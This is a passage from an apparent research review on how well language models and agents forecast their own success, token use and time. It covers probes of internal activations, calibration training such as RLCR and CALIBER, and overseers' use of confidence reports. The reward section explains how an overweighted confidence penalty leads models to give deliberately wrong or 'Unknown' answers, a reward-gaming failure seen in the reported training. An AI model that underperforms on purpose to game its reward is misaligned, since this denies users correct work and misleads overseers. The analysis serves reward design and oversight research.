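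*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading agents across four environments. At each step, the agent had to give upper and lower bounds on the budget it still needed, and warn the user if it was unlikely to finish. The agents were consistently too optimistic and kept using their budget on tasks that were likely to fail. More capable agents were not necessarily better forecasters, as the correlation between capability and forecasting skill was only about 0.35. Lin and colleagues also found that training can improve the forecasts.

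### Why forecasts of time are too high and forecasts of tokens too low

Agents overestimate their minutes but underestimate their tokens, which seems odd because a run that uses more tokens normally takes longer. This may be because Bai and colleagues tested older models on software tasks only, whereas the time forecasts came from newer models on a wide mixture of work. That is probably not the whole explanation, because GPT-5.5 also overestimated its time on programming tasks, forecasting 72 minutes on average for runs that took 17.5.

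The token study's prompt included a worked example in which an agent estimated about 1.27 million tokens for an imaginary task, and this could have pulled the forecasts down. The researchers removed the example for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the two models that could still follow the instructions without it. Their underestimates grew larger and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21, so the example had been improving the forecasts.

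A better explanation for the token forecasts is the way that costs accumulate. At each call, an agent reads the whole history of its work again. Ouyang and colleagues describe a stretch of work by the number of calls n, the growth in input length g, and the remainder b = C − nL, where C is the total number of tokens used and L is the input length at the start. If stretch A comes just before stretch B, the remainder for both together is

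b_A + b_B + n_B g_A.

The last term is there because each of B's calls reads everything that A added. Suppose the input starts at 10,000 tokens and every call adds 2,000. Twenty calls read 580,000 tokens in total, and forty read 1,960,000. An agent that expects 20 calls and needs 40 will therefore read 3.4 times as many tokens as it predicted, even if its arithmetic is correct.

This fits the finding that forecasts were usually worse for tokens read than for tokens written. But the models also underestimated the tokens they wrote, which are counted only once as output, so they probably expected too few steps as well. Overconfidence about success would lead to this, because an agent that expects its first solution to work will not allow for repeated attempts. Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on tasks that all eight models failed than on tasks that all eight solved.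 The difference was about two million tokens for Kimi-K2.

Agents that expect too few steps should also forecast too little time, so something else must push their time forecasts up. The most likely explanation is that they underestimate their own speed. An agent that forecasts half the tokens and three times the minutes is assuming that it works at a sixth of its real speed. At 80 tokens per second, roughly the rate that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured for Fable, writing the 18,500 output tokens in the worked example would take less than four minutes, while a person would need several hours to type as much.

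Agents may base their time forecasts on how long work takes people, which training text often describes. In a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5 and Sol how long each task would take them and how long it would take a skilled human. The models overestimated their own times most on short tasks, where neither expected to be faster than the human. On long tasks, they expected to be up to about ten times faster, and their forecasts were more accurate. This pattern would appear if the models started from human times and adjusted them too little, but other explanations are possible. Neither research team collected forecasts of both time and tokens for the same runs. Doing so, and telling some of the agents how fast they generate text, would directly test whether agents start from human times.

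### What the answers depend on

Small changes in a question can alter the forecast. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed Fable 5's time estimates by a factor of 1.11 and Sol's by 1.07. Asking about a skilled human instead of the model itself changed Fable 5's estimates by a factor of about four and Sol's by about three. These effects are much smaller than the errors in some forecasts, but large enough to matter when comparing studies that use different prompts.

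Asking a model how confident it is may also miss information that the model could report. Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, had 12 models attempt 38 kinds of task and then rate their confidence and six other things, including the effort the task required and their ability to do it. Effort and ability often predicted failure better than confidence did. On standard tasks, the best rating for each model had an AUROC 10.1 points higher than confidence for proprietary models and 8.4 points higher for open ones. These gains are somewhat overstated, because choosing the best of several ratings after seeing the results favours ratings that did well by chance. The models also gave most of their ratings after attempting the tasks, though the researchers report that thinking about effort and ability beforehand helped too. A poor AUROC for stated confidence therefore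 doesn't show that a model has no usable information about its chances of success. Researchers can also look for such information in a model's internal activations.

Estimates may also depend on which agent gives them. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, the estimating agent shared a model with the working agent but had not done the work, and it had only the information about the run that the researchers showed it. This isolates the effect of information, but it tests how well a model judges work like its own, which may differ from how well an agent forecasts a task it is in the middle of. This difference may also help explain why estimates fell during the runs in this study but rose for the Sonnet models, which were forecasting their own work. An outside observer told to look for signs of confusion may think unfinished work is failing when the agent doing it would think it is progressing.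 The models and tasks also differed, so the comparison cannot show whether this explanation is correct.

A model may also favour its own work. On 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own solutions an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%. Gemini did the opposite, giving its own solutions 72% and GPT's 91%. All four averages were far above the true success rates. Asking a second model is not a reliable check either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

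It can be unclear whether a reasoning model makes its forecast before doing the work. A model that reasons privately before replying can solve a short problem in full and then report how confident it is in the answer. A good forecast is then no evidence that the model could have predicted the result before solving the problem. Barkan and colleagues prevented this in their first two experiments by setting the reasoning allowance to zero, so those results do not cover the models as people normally use them. Long agent tasks avoid the problem because an agent cannot learn from thought alone what is in a file it has not opened or whether a test will pass, so much of the work is still undone when it gives its forecast.

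## What can be read from a model's internal state before it finishes

For each token in a chain of thought, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers, typically several thousand, called activations or the hidden state. Without asking the model anything, researchers can test whether the activations partway through a run carry information about how it will end. They usually do this with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the activations without changing the model.

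To train a probe for correctness, they run the model on many problems, save the hidden state h at a chosen point in each run, and record whether the final answer was right. They then choose weights w and a constant b so that

P(correct) = σ(w·h + b)

fits the recorded outcomes, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Finally, they measure the probe's AUROC on runs it has not seen. A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information correlated with success. The information may concern only the question, though, and the model may be unable to use or report it.

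### Correctness after four tokens

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, used probes to predict from the hidden states of the reasoning model Qwen3-8B whether its final answer would be correct. The test used 1,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, half easy and half hard. The probes read the hidden states of the last four tokens at ten points between token 4 and token 512. Their AUROC was already 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. A baseline using the length so far and the model's uncertainty about its next token reached at most 0.59.

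The probes did worse later in the chain, which David attributes to a selection effect. All 1,500 chains had a fourth token, but only 566 were still running at token 512. Most of the easy problems had finished by then, leaving hard ones that the model usually got wrong. Within each half, the probe's accuracy stayed nearly constant, so the overall decline did not mean the signal was fading. David also stopped every run at 512 tokens, so the 566 longest chains had no room left for an answer, and some of the "incorrect" runs were probably unfinished.

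Much of the early signal could come from problem difficulty. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so predicting success from the easy or hard label alone would give an AUROC of 0.77. After four tokens, the probe had an AUROC of 0.77 within the easy half and 0.72 within the hard half. It was therefore detecting more than the label, but this could still be difficulty, which also varies within each half.

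### Separating the question from the run

Before a model writes anything, its activations contain some information about p, the chance that a random rollout succeeds. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from before the first generated token and found that the probes predict success. The difficulty these probes detect is specific to the model and differs from human judgments of difficulty. The probes can't show how a particular run is going, because they use only activations from before it starts.

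Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how the two kinds of information mix in a single score. If a fraction λ of the success–failure pairs behind an AUROC come from the same question, then

AUROC = λ × AUROC(same question) + (1 − λ) × AUROC(different questions).

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two software tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A forecaster who predicts a 90% chance of success for every run of the first task and 10% for every run of the second uses no information about individual runs, but has an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC compares each successful run with each failed run, which makes 100 pairs here. Only 18 of these pairs come from the same task, and on those the forecaster scores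 0.5, the same as chance. In the large collections of agent runs that the researchers studied, more than 99.93% of pairs came from different combinations of model and task, so the overall score hardly measured whether a forecaster could distinguish a model's successful runs from its failed runs on the same task.

One control is to give a second forecaster only the question and measure how much the probe adds to its predictions. The other is to run the model many times on the same question and test whether the probe scores successful rollouts higher than failed ones. David used neither control, and the second was impossible with only one rollout per problem.

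Bulut reconstructed that experiment with public data, using 128 MATH problems and 256 rollouts of each from a different reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. After four tokens, the probe's AUROC was 0.849, almost the same as David's. Among rollouts of the same problem, it was at chance, 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), and it stayed there at the nine later points, up to token 512.

The reconstruction's overall AUROC fell to 0.586 by token 16, whereas David's stayed around 0.8 past token 100. The difference in models or the much smaller number of problems might explain this, so the reconstruction is most informative about the four-token result. Bulut also found exceptions in three of the 22 problems with enough failures to analyse. For each of these three, a probe fitted to that problem alone separated good and bad rollouts from the fourth token, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.92. In two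 of them, the failed rollouts were at most a quarter of the usual length because the model had answered without really reasoning.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) applied both controls and obtained a more positive result. The model, Ouro-RLTT, runs the same layers four times for each token. On logic puzzles, the probe read the model's internal state over only the first 48 tokens of rollouts that had not yet stated an answer. Across questions, the probe did no better than a baseline that used features of the question and the probabilities of the tokens written so far. But when one rollout of a question was right and another wrong, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs. It seems to detect that a rollout will answer early, since it did well when the wrong rollout answered first and was near chance otherwise. A simple classifier that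 read the same 48 tokens as text did equally well. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the probe picked the right rollout in only 53% of pairs, too close to chance to count as a signal.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) also compared rollouts of the same problem, but only after the reasoning was complete. In ordinary language models, the probe predicted error more strongly for wrong rollouts than for right ones. There was no such difference in the one reasoning model tested, though only 14 of its problems had both right and wrong rollouts.

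| | When the probe reads | AUROC across questions | AUROC of the difficulty baseline | AUROC within a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | After 4 tokens | 0.84 | None | None |
| Yuan and colleagues | After the first step | 0.79 | None | None at this stage |
| Bulut | After 4 tokens | 0.849 | 0.981, from the success rate of other rollouts | 0.496 |
| Kirin | After 48 tokens | 0.683 | 0.681, from question features and token probabilities | 0.740 |

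Agents show a similar pattern. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early monitors, including probes, had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.55 among runs of the same task, though they improved later in the run. Much more information can become available as a run proceeds, even without access to the model's internal state. In *Divergent Paths* (2026), classifiers fitted to a single task used only the agent's visible actions and observations to predict the outcomes of new runs, with AUROCs of up to 0.95.

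Researchers can also measure the state of a computation directly by stopping a chain partway and sampling many continuations. The fraction that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success from that point. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) used this method to find the step at which a recoverable chain became almost certain to fail. Its probe for Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.81 at the end of the reasoning, versus 0.77 for a classifier using simple text features. In 81% of failed chains with such a step, the probe still gave at least a 50% chance of success. No single probe located this step better than a rule based only on the length of the chain.

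### Progress and length

A probe can also estimate how much of the reasoning is still to come. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, generated one chain of reasoning for each of about 25,000 mathematics problems and divided each chain into ten equal parts. They trained probes to predict which part a token came from using only that token's hidden state. The best probe, on Qwen3-4B, was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, and was off by about one part on average. Its accuracy fell to 21.2% on chains longer than 16,000 tokens, which were not in its training data.

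Token position alone provides much of the information about how far a model has progressed through its reasoning. If chains usually run to 5,000 tokens, token 2,500 is probably about halfway. On benchmark problems, the best probe for DeepScaleR-1.5B was only a little more accurate than an estimate based on position. The probe missed the true progress by 15.7 percentage points on average, while dividing the current position by the average chain length for that benchmark missed by 18.5.

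Some of the error is unavoidable because the rest of the chain depends on random draws. When Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues sampled eight continuations from the same point, the implied progress varied by an average of 2.7 percentage points for Qwen3-4B and 6.5 for the smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The forecast errors were several times larger, so most of the uncertainty came from the computation or the method rather than the sampling.

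In *Fuel Gauge*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026) use a similar signal to predict how long the reasoning will be. They train a small network on 200 reasoning chains to estimate a "fuel level" from the last eight hidden states. The level should fall in a straight line from 1 at the start of the reasoning to 0 at the end, so they extend a line through the estimates so far to predict where it will reach 0. For example, if the level is 0.8 after 1,000 tokens, the predicted length is 5,000 tokens in total.

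On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the forecasts for Qwen3-8B had a relative error of 27%. Always predicting the average length gave an error of 50%, and a network of the same design trained to predict the length directly gave 58%. These figures average over every token of every chain, including those near the end, so they don't show how well the method works at the start, where it should be least reliable. For example, at token 10 of a 5,000-token chain, the correct reading is 0.998, but a reading of 0.99 would imply a length of only 1,000 tokens.

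Yang and colleagues also altered the hidden states to raise or lower the fuel reading, and the chains became longer or shorter almost in proportion. The reading is therefore connected to something that affects when the model stops. But the same result would occur if the model became steadily more inclined to stop, without any early estimate of the total length. They also did not compare rollouts of the same question, so the reading could reflect the question's difficulty, since harder questions generally produce longer chains.

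### Little foresight beyond the next steps

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) directly tested how much of a chain of thought is present before the model writes it. They trained probes on 12 kinds of task to predict the next eight tokens, the total length and the final answer. They used Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on these tasks to make foresight as likely as possible.

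In the Parity task, the model must determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The sequence fixes the answer from the start, so all the uncertainty is computational. For the specially trained model, the probe could not detect the answer until the count was complete. It gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 when the model had one digit left to count, and 0.97 once it had counted the last one. A probe that predicts whether the model will be correct might still do well, because a model that counts reliably will probably be right whether the answer is even or odd.

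The probes could often predict the answer to general-knowledge questions from the first few tokens. These predictions were less accurate than the model's answers when it skipped the reasoning, so they probably reflect a first impression rather than a plan.

The probes could also predict the wording only a short way ahead. The right token was among a probe's top five guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy then declined. The probes could predict further ahead on Parity and other tasks where the reasoning follows a fixed pattern. They also predicted the total length well on Parity, but there the length grows with the sequence, which the model is given. They predicted length poorly on a task about following links around a loop, where it depends on the path between two points.

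### Whether models use an internal confidence signal

A probe might detect information that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. To test for this, researchers change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain.

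Researchers took 25 questions on which the model Gemma 3 27B was confident and 25 on which it was not, all answered correctly, and subtracted the average activations of the second group from those of the first. Adding this vector while the model answered new questions should raise its confidence, and subtracting it should lower it. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they subtracted the vector most strongly and 7.0% when they added it most strongly. They attribute 67% of the effect to confidence shifting from abstaining to the real answers, or 71% after accounting for question difficulty.

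This is good evidence that the altered activations affect the decision. The 67% figure is less informative, because the measure of confidence includes the probability of the "abstain" option, which is nearly the same as the decision. The vector has a related weakness, since the researchers defined a confident question as one where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining.

A test on GPT-4o avoids this problem but is only correlational. It measured the model's confidence before offering the option to abstain, and this confidence predicted later abstentions far better than the question's difficulty did. Both experiments concern facts that a model can give in a single token, so they do not show that a model partway through a long chain of thought tracks how the chain is going.

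A signal that affects whether a model abstains from answering does not necessarily help it reason better. When Yuan and colleagues altered activations along the direction their probe associated with errors, accuracy rose by at most four percentage points. Transplanting activations from correct rollouts into new ones usually made the answers worse.

### Why stated confidence can leave information out

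On 200 mathematics problems, Yuan and colleagues compared a probe of Qwen2.5-3B's internal state with the confidence the model stated about the same reasoning. The probe had an AUROC of 0.95, while the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.67. On average, the model rated its confidence at 4.87 out of 5 when it was right and 4.55 when it was wrong. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model conceals what it has detected, but there are more ordinary explanations.

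The probe had an advantage because the researchers trained it on 100 problems with known outcomes, while the model had to state its confidence without such training. Activations can contain useful information that the model has never learned to express as a number. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) calls this a readout failure. It cites Miao and Ungar, who found that the direction in a model's activations that tracks accuracy is at right angles to the one that tracks stated confidence. If so, the stated number can change while the information about accuracy stays the same.

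Training for conversation may also affect the confidence a model states. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 30 models on 10 tasks and found that models trained to follow instructions often stated higher confidence but were not reliably better calibrated. The paper defines internal confidence as the probabilities a model gives to its outputs, which are an incomplete summary of its hidden state. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's activations just before it answers contain more information about confidence than either its output probabilities or its stated confidence.

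The probe results don't show that the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.6 or of coding agents predict outcomes better than those systems' poor stated forecasts do. The probe studies mostly used small open models on mathematics, and many of the probes read the activations after reasoning had begun. The stated forecasts came from larger models, often before they started tasks that would take dozens of steps. Outside researchers can't probe the proprietary models because they have no access to the activations. A fair comparison would take both measures at the same point in the same rollouts, compare rollouts of the same question, and train the model's stated forecasts on the same outcomes as the probe.

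## Training models to state calibrated confidence

Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a problem, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer gets the same score whether the model was 55% or 99% sure of it, so the score doesn't discourage overconfidence. Several research groups now have models state a probability with each answer and reward them for its accuracy. They have to choose the reward carefully, because some rewards teach a model to give wrong answers on purpose.

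### What a squared-error reward encourages

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states a confidence of q. The expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The report q affects only the last term, which is smallest when q = p. If the reward falls as the squared error rises, the best report is therefore the true probability.

But the model also chooses the answer. If the reward is only 1 minus the squared error of the stated confidence, the best report earns 1 − p(1 − p) on average, where p is the chance that the answer is right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then earns 0.76, while one that is certain to be wrong earns 1 if the model states 0% confidence. A model could therefore get a perfect score by answering "unknown" to every question and stating 0%.

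Adding a point for a correct answer removes this incentive. The reward is then 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, and the best report earns

p − p(1 − p) = p².

An answer with a 60% chance of being right gets an expected reward of 0.36, and one that is certain to be wrong gets zero, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

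A reward that combines correctness with a squared-error penalty on stated confidence can favor wrong answers if the penalty's weight is too large. If the penalty counts double, a model with probability p of being right earns at most p − 2p(1 − p) = 2p² − p on average, which is negative when p is below one half. On such questions, the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns zero. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, prove a general rule for rewards that make honest reports best. A model never gains by lowering its chance of success, provided that a right answer stated with almost no confidence still earns at least as much as a wrong one. If the squared error has weight k, the right answer earns 1 − k and the wrong one earns 0, so k must not exceed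 1. A logarithmic penalty fails this condition at any weight, because its penalty for a right answer grows without limit as the stated confidence approaches zero.

Tan and colleagues also trained small models with these rewards. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on a version of HotpotQA with some of the passages removed. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several passages.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
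|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double penalty, accuracy fell proportionally more on harder questions, as the theory predicts. The model sometimes wrote "Unknown" and gave a confidence of zero. The same reward reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but barely changed it on another. The theory can be used to work out when giving up earns a higher reward, but not whether a model will learn to give up during training.

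### Rewarding confidence after the answer

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models with a method they call RLCR, in which the reward is correctness minus the squared error of the stated confidence. The model reasons, answers, writes a short analysis of its uncertainty and then states its confidence. The answer is already right or wrong by then, but Damani and colleagues point out that a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain which it is.

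One copy of Qwen2.5-7B was trained on HotpotQA and another on mathematics, and each was then tested on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question. Each cell gives the figure for correctness-only training first, then the figure for RLCR.

| Training and test questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on HotpotQA | 63.0%, 62.1% | 0.37, 0.03 | 0.50, 0.69 |
| Trained on HotpotQA, tested on six other sets | 53.9%, 56.2% | 0.46, 0.21 | 0.50, 0.68 |
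| Trained and tested on mathematics | 72.9%, 72.7% | 0.26, 0.10 | 0.47, 0.67 |
| Trained on mathematics, tested on five other sets | 52.5%, 50.9% | 0.49, 0.25 | 0.52, 0.60 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR's Brier score was 0.21. Stating the model's average success rate as its confidence on every question would have scored 0.235, so the trained model beat that baseline, while the untrained agents on command-line tasks did not beat theirs. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

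Training may partly teach the model to report information it already had. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) also trains models to state their confidence, and concludes that the pretrained model already contains the confidence signal and that training helps the model put it into words. This would fit the earlier finding that a probe can predict a model's errors much better than the model's stated confidence does without such training.

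In theory the calibration reward does not reduce accuracy, and in these experiments it reduced it only a little, but Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, found a larger loss. They trained Qwen3-8B for correctness alone and used its rollouts to train a small separate network that estimates confidence from the hidden states. On five mathematics sets, RLCR was 9.9 percentage points less accurate than this model. DCPO, which applies the confidence reward only to the tokens that state the confidence, was 5.0 points less accurate. The separate network was better calibrated than both and better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers, but it does not change the model's own output.

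RLCR's larger loss may come partly from its reward. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer receives 2q more reward than a wrong one. At 10% confidence, that difference is only 0.2, compared with 1 under correctness-only training, so the model may have less incentive to improve on hard questions.

### Different targets before and after reasoning

RLCR trains a model to state its confidence after reasoning, when the work is finished. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. The study used models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, and 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The reward gives equal weight to a correct answer, a valid format, the confidence stated before reasoning and the confidence stated after it.

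The two forecasts need different targets because the model has different information when it makes them. Before reasoning, it has only the question, so the best forecast is the chance that a random rollout will succeed. CALIBER estimates this chance from 32 rollouts of each problem. If 20 are correct, it trains the pre-confidence in all 32 towards 20/32, or 62.5%. After reasoning, the model also has its own working and answer, so the best forecast is the probability that this particular answer is right. The post-confidence target is therefore 1 for each of the 20 correct rollouts and 0 for each of the other 12.

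Swapping the targets would train pre-confidence on the result of a single rollout. This target is noisy, but it equals p on average, so the best report would still be p. Post-confidence would be trained on the success rate, which is misleading because a model that has noticed a fatal mistake in its working would be trained to state 62.5% instead of a confidence near zero.

Training both forecasts together from the start failed because the model's pre-confidence collapsed to a few values and never recovered. The training method compares each rollout's total reward with the average for the same problem. Suppose the success rate is 50% and the model outputs a pre-confidence of 80% in some rollouts and 90% in others. The 80% forecast receives a reward of 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 and the 90% forecast receives 1 − 0.4² = 0.84, a difference of only 0.07. In the same group, if post-confidence is 90%, a right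 answer receives 1.8 more than a wrong one. The reward for pre-confidence therefore has little influence on what the model learns.

Finlay and colleagues solved this with a warm-up stage that rewards only the pre-confidence and the format. The stage took 400 of the 500 training steps for the smaller model and 100 for the larger one. By the end of it, each model was using a wide range of confidence values.

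CALIBER was compared with RLCR and simplified versions of three other methods on held-out problems of the same kind. CALIBER's figures are for post-confidence.

| Method | When the model states confidence | Target | ECE, AUROC (7B) | ECE, AUROC (30B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration training | After | None | 0.208, 0.644 | 0.137, 0.609 |
| Correctness only | After | None | 0.211, 0.502 | 0.162, 0.528 |
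| RLCR | After | This rollout's result | 0.092, 0.753 | 0.029, 0.807 |
| COREA-lite | After | Success rate | 0.079, 0.793 | 0.039, 0.787 |
| CoCA-lite | Before | Success rate | 0.070, 0.681 | 0.023, 0.508 |
| DCPO-lite | After | Average of the two | 0.059, 0.780 | 0.027, 0.811 |
| CALIBER | Before and after | One for each | 0.028, 0.806 | 0.022, 0.797 |

For the 7B model, CALIBER had half the ECE of the best single-confidence method. It was less accurate than correctness-only training, by 0.9 percentage points for the 7B model and 1.6 points for the 30B model. Finlay and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint using the same test problems, so all these results are probably slightly better than they would be on new problems.

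On the 30B model, CoCA-lite had a low ECE of 0.023, but its AUROC of 0.508 was close to chance, meaning that its stated confidence barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. The model solved 82.8% of the problems, and it would have got almost exactly the same Brier score, 0.143, by stating 83% confidence every time.

COREA-lite may have done well despite its misleading target because it, like the probes, can get a high AUROC by recognising hard problems rather than by judging individual rollouts.

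### How good the forecasts before reasoning are

For CALIBER's pre-confidence, Finlay and colleagues report only averages. SimpleQA is a set of obscure factual questions, very different from the training problems.

| | Success rate | Pre-confidence: right, wrong | Post-confidence: right, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 78.0% | 78.5%, 62.6% | 83.5%, 54.5% |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5.0% | 42.9%, 37.2% | 46.8%, 33.9% |
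| 30B, mathematics | 81.7% | 93.6%, 91.2% | 86.8%, 64.6% |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 4.9% | 87.8%, 87.6% | 53.4%, 44.3% |

On mathematics, the smaller model's average pre-confidence was about 75%, close to its success rate, and was noticeably higher for problems it went on to solve. The larger model's pre-confidence was about 93% and hardly differed between problems it solved and problems it did not. On SimpleQA, the larger model gave itself an 88% chance of answering correctly but was right 5% of the time.

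The larger model's confidence also fell during reasoning, by an average of about 10 points on mathematics and 43 on SimpleQA. A consistent forecaster would have anticipated such a regular fall and started lower. The training rewards each forecast separately and does not require average confidence before reasoning to match average confidence after it.

### Unfamiliar questions

The next table compares the ECE of CALIBER's post-confidence with that of the best single-confidence method for each test and with that of a version of CALIBER with the targets swapped. GPQA has difficult science questions, and TriviaQA has general-knowledge questions.

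| | 7B: best single, swapped, CALIBER | 30B: best single, swapped, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.059, 0.024, 0.028 | 0.023, 0.087, 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.127, 0.123, 0.093 | 0.090, 0.143, 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.121, 0.128, 0.082 | 0.119, 0.256, 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 0.464, 0.529, 0.296 | 0.374, 0.536, 0.399 |

On familiar problems, the swapped version of the 7B model was as well calibrated as CALIBER. On all three unfamiliar sets, CALIBER had the lower ECE at both sizes, which supports matching each forecast to its own target. The comparison is slightly confounded because the swapped version's warm-up also rewarded correct answers.

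Some calibration carried over to the new questions. Always stating 78%, the 7B model's success rate on mathematics, would give an ECE of 0.73 on SimpleQA, much worse than CALIBER's 0.30. But the model's stated confidence on SimpleQA still averaged about 35%, while only 5% of its answers were right. Its Brier score was 0.163, worse than the 0.048 it would get by always stating 5%. On GPQA, the 7B model's Brier score was also slightly worse than that of a constant forecast, at 0.246 against 0.236.

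This may be difficult partly because models start with a narrow range of confidences. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. They also prove that the less often a model states a confidence value, the tighter the limit on how strongly training can push that value up or down. A model that almost never states 20% therefore has little chance to learn when 20% is right. CALIBER's warm-up deals with a similar problem.

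Their remedy is to show the model examples with a wide range of confidences before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence to the average of the question's success rate and the answer's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 60% of the time, its right answers get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. The researchers select equal numbers of examples for each target value, and train the model to imitate the reasoning only in the correct answers. This preparation reduced RLCR's ECE on eight unfamiliar datasets from 0.31 to 0.18, which is still large, and it also helped four other methods.

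Related methods have the same difficulty with new kinds of question. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) presents a method that certifies the opening part of a chain of thought as free of errors, with a target failure rate of 5%. When calibrated on arithmetic, the method failed 14.8% of the time on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. In the reverse test, calibrated on GSM8K and tested on arithmetic, it failed 5.1% of the time. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that signals read from hidden states before the model solves a problem also transfer unreliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics.

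### Agents and unfinished work

RLCR and CALIBER show that training can produce good calibration on short questions with checkable answers, when the test questions resemble the training ones. An agent needs to update its forecasts over many steps. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to state, with every action, its probability of eventually completing the task. The reward compared each forecast with the final outcome. The main test was ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household tasks.

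Over all steps, the ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, and the agent solved about as many tasks as before. Much of this gain came from learning that success was rare. Failed attempts lasted longer, so only 5.7% of steps came from successful attempts. An agent that stated 5.7% at every step would get a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

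The forecasts from the first three steps are better evidence of skill. Their AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, and their Brier scores of 0.137 to 0.157 were slightly better than the 0.161 of a constant forecast. But the agent had mainly learned to recognise which tasks it would fail. Training did not detectably improve its ability to tell successes from failures among attempts at the same task. In a second game, TextWorld, this ability improved for forecasts from the first three steps, but the gain disappeared when forecasts from the whole episode were included. Both are simple text games, so the results may not extend to long programming tasks.

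In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a second model judge unfinished programming runs against a checklist written for the task. On SWE-bench Verified, using these judgments instead of random choice to decide which runs to continue raised the success rate of the agent Nemotron 3 Ultra from 58.6% to 67.6%. The judge's scores only rank runs of the same task, so they don't give the probability that a run will succeed.

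Some early results also concern forecasts made partway through a single chain of thought. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) interrupts the reasoning and asks for a trial answer. When the model is more confident in this answer, the answer is more likely to be right and further reasoning helps less. *RL-ARC* (2026) trains the model with a reward that uses the confidence it states during its reasoning as well as at the end.

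All the methods that train on success and failure need a way to tell whether an answer is right. *Position* (2026) points out that a model cannot compute its own success rate without some outside source of truth. An essay or a research plan may have no such source, or people may disagree about what counts as success. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) attempts to calibrate models without labelled answers. If such a method relies on agreement between a model's own answers, it could teach the model to be confident in a mistake it makes every time.

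## What an overseer can do with reported confidence

An overseer, which may be a person or another program, uses a confidence report to decide whether to accept a piece of work, check it, stop it early, or escalate it to a person or a stronger system. How accurate the report needs to be depends on the downsides of each option.

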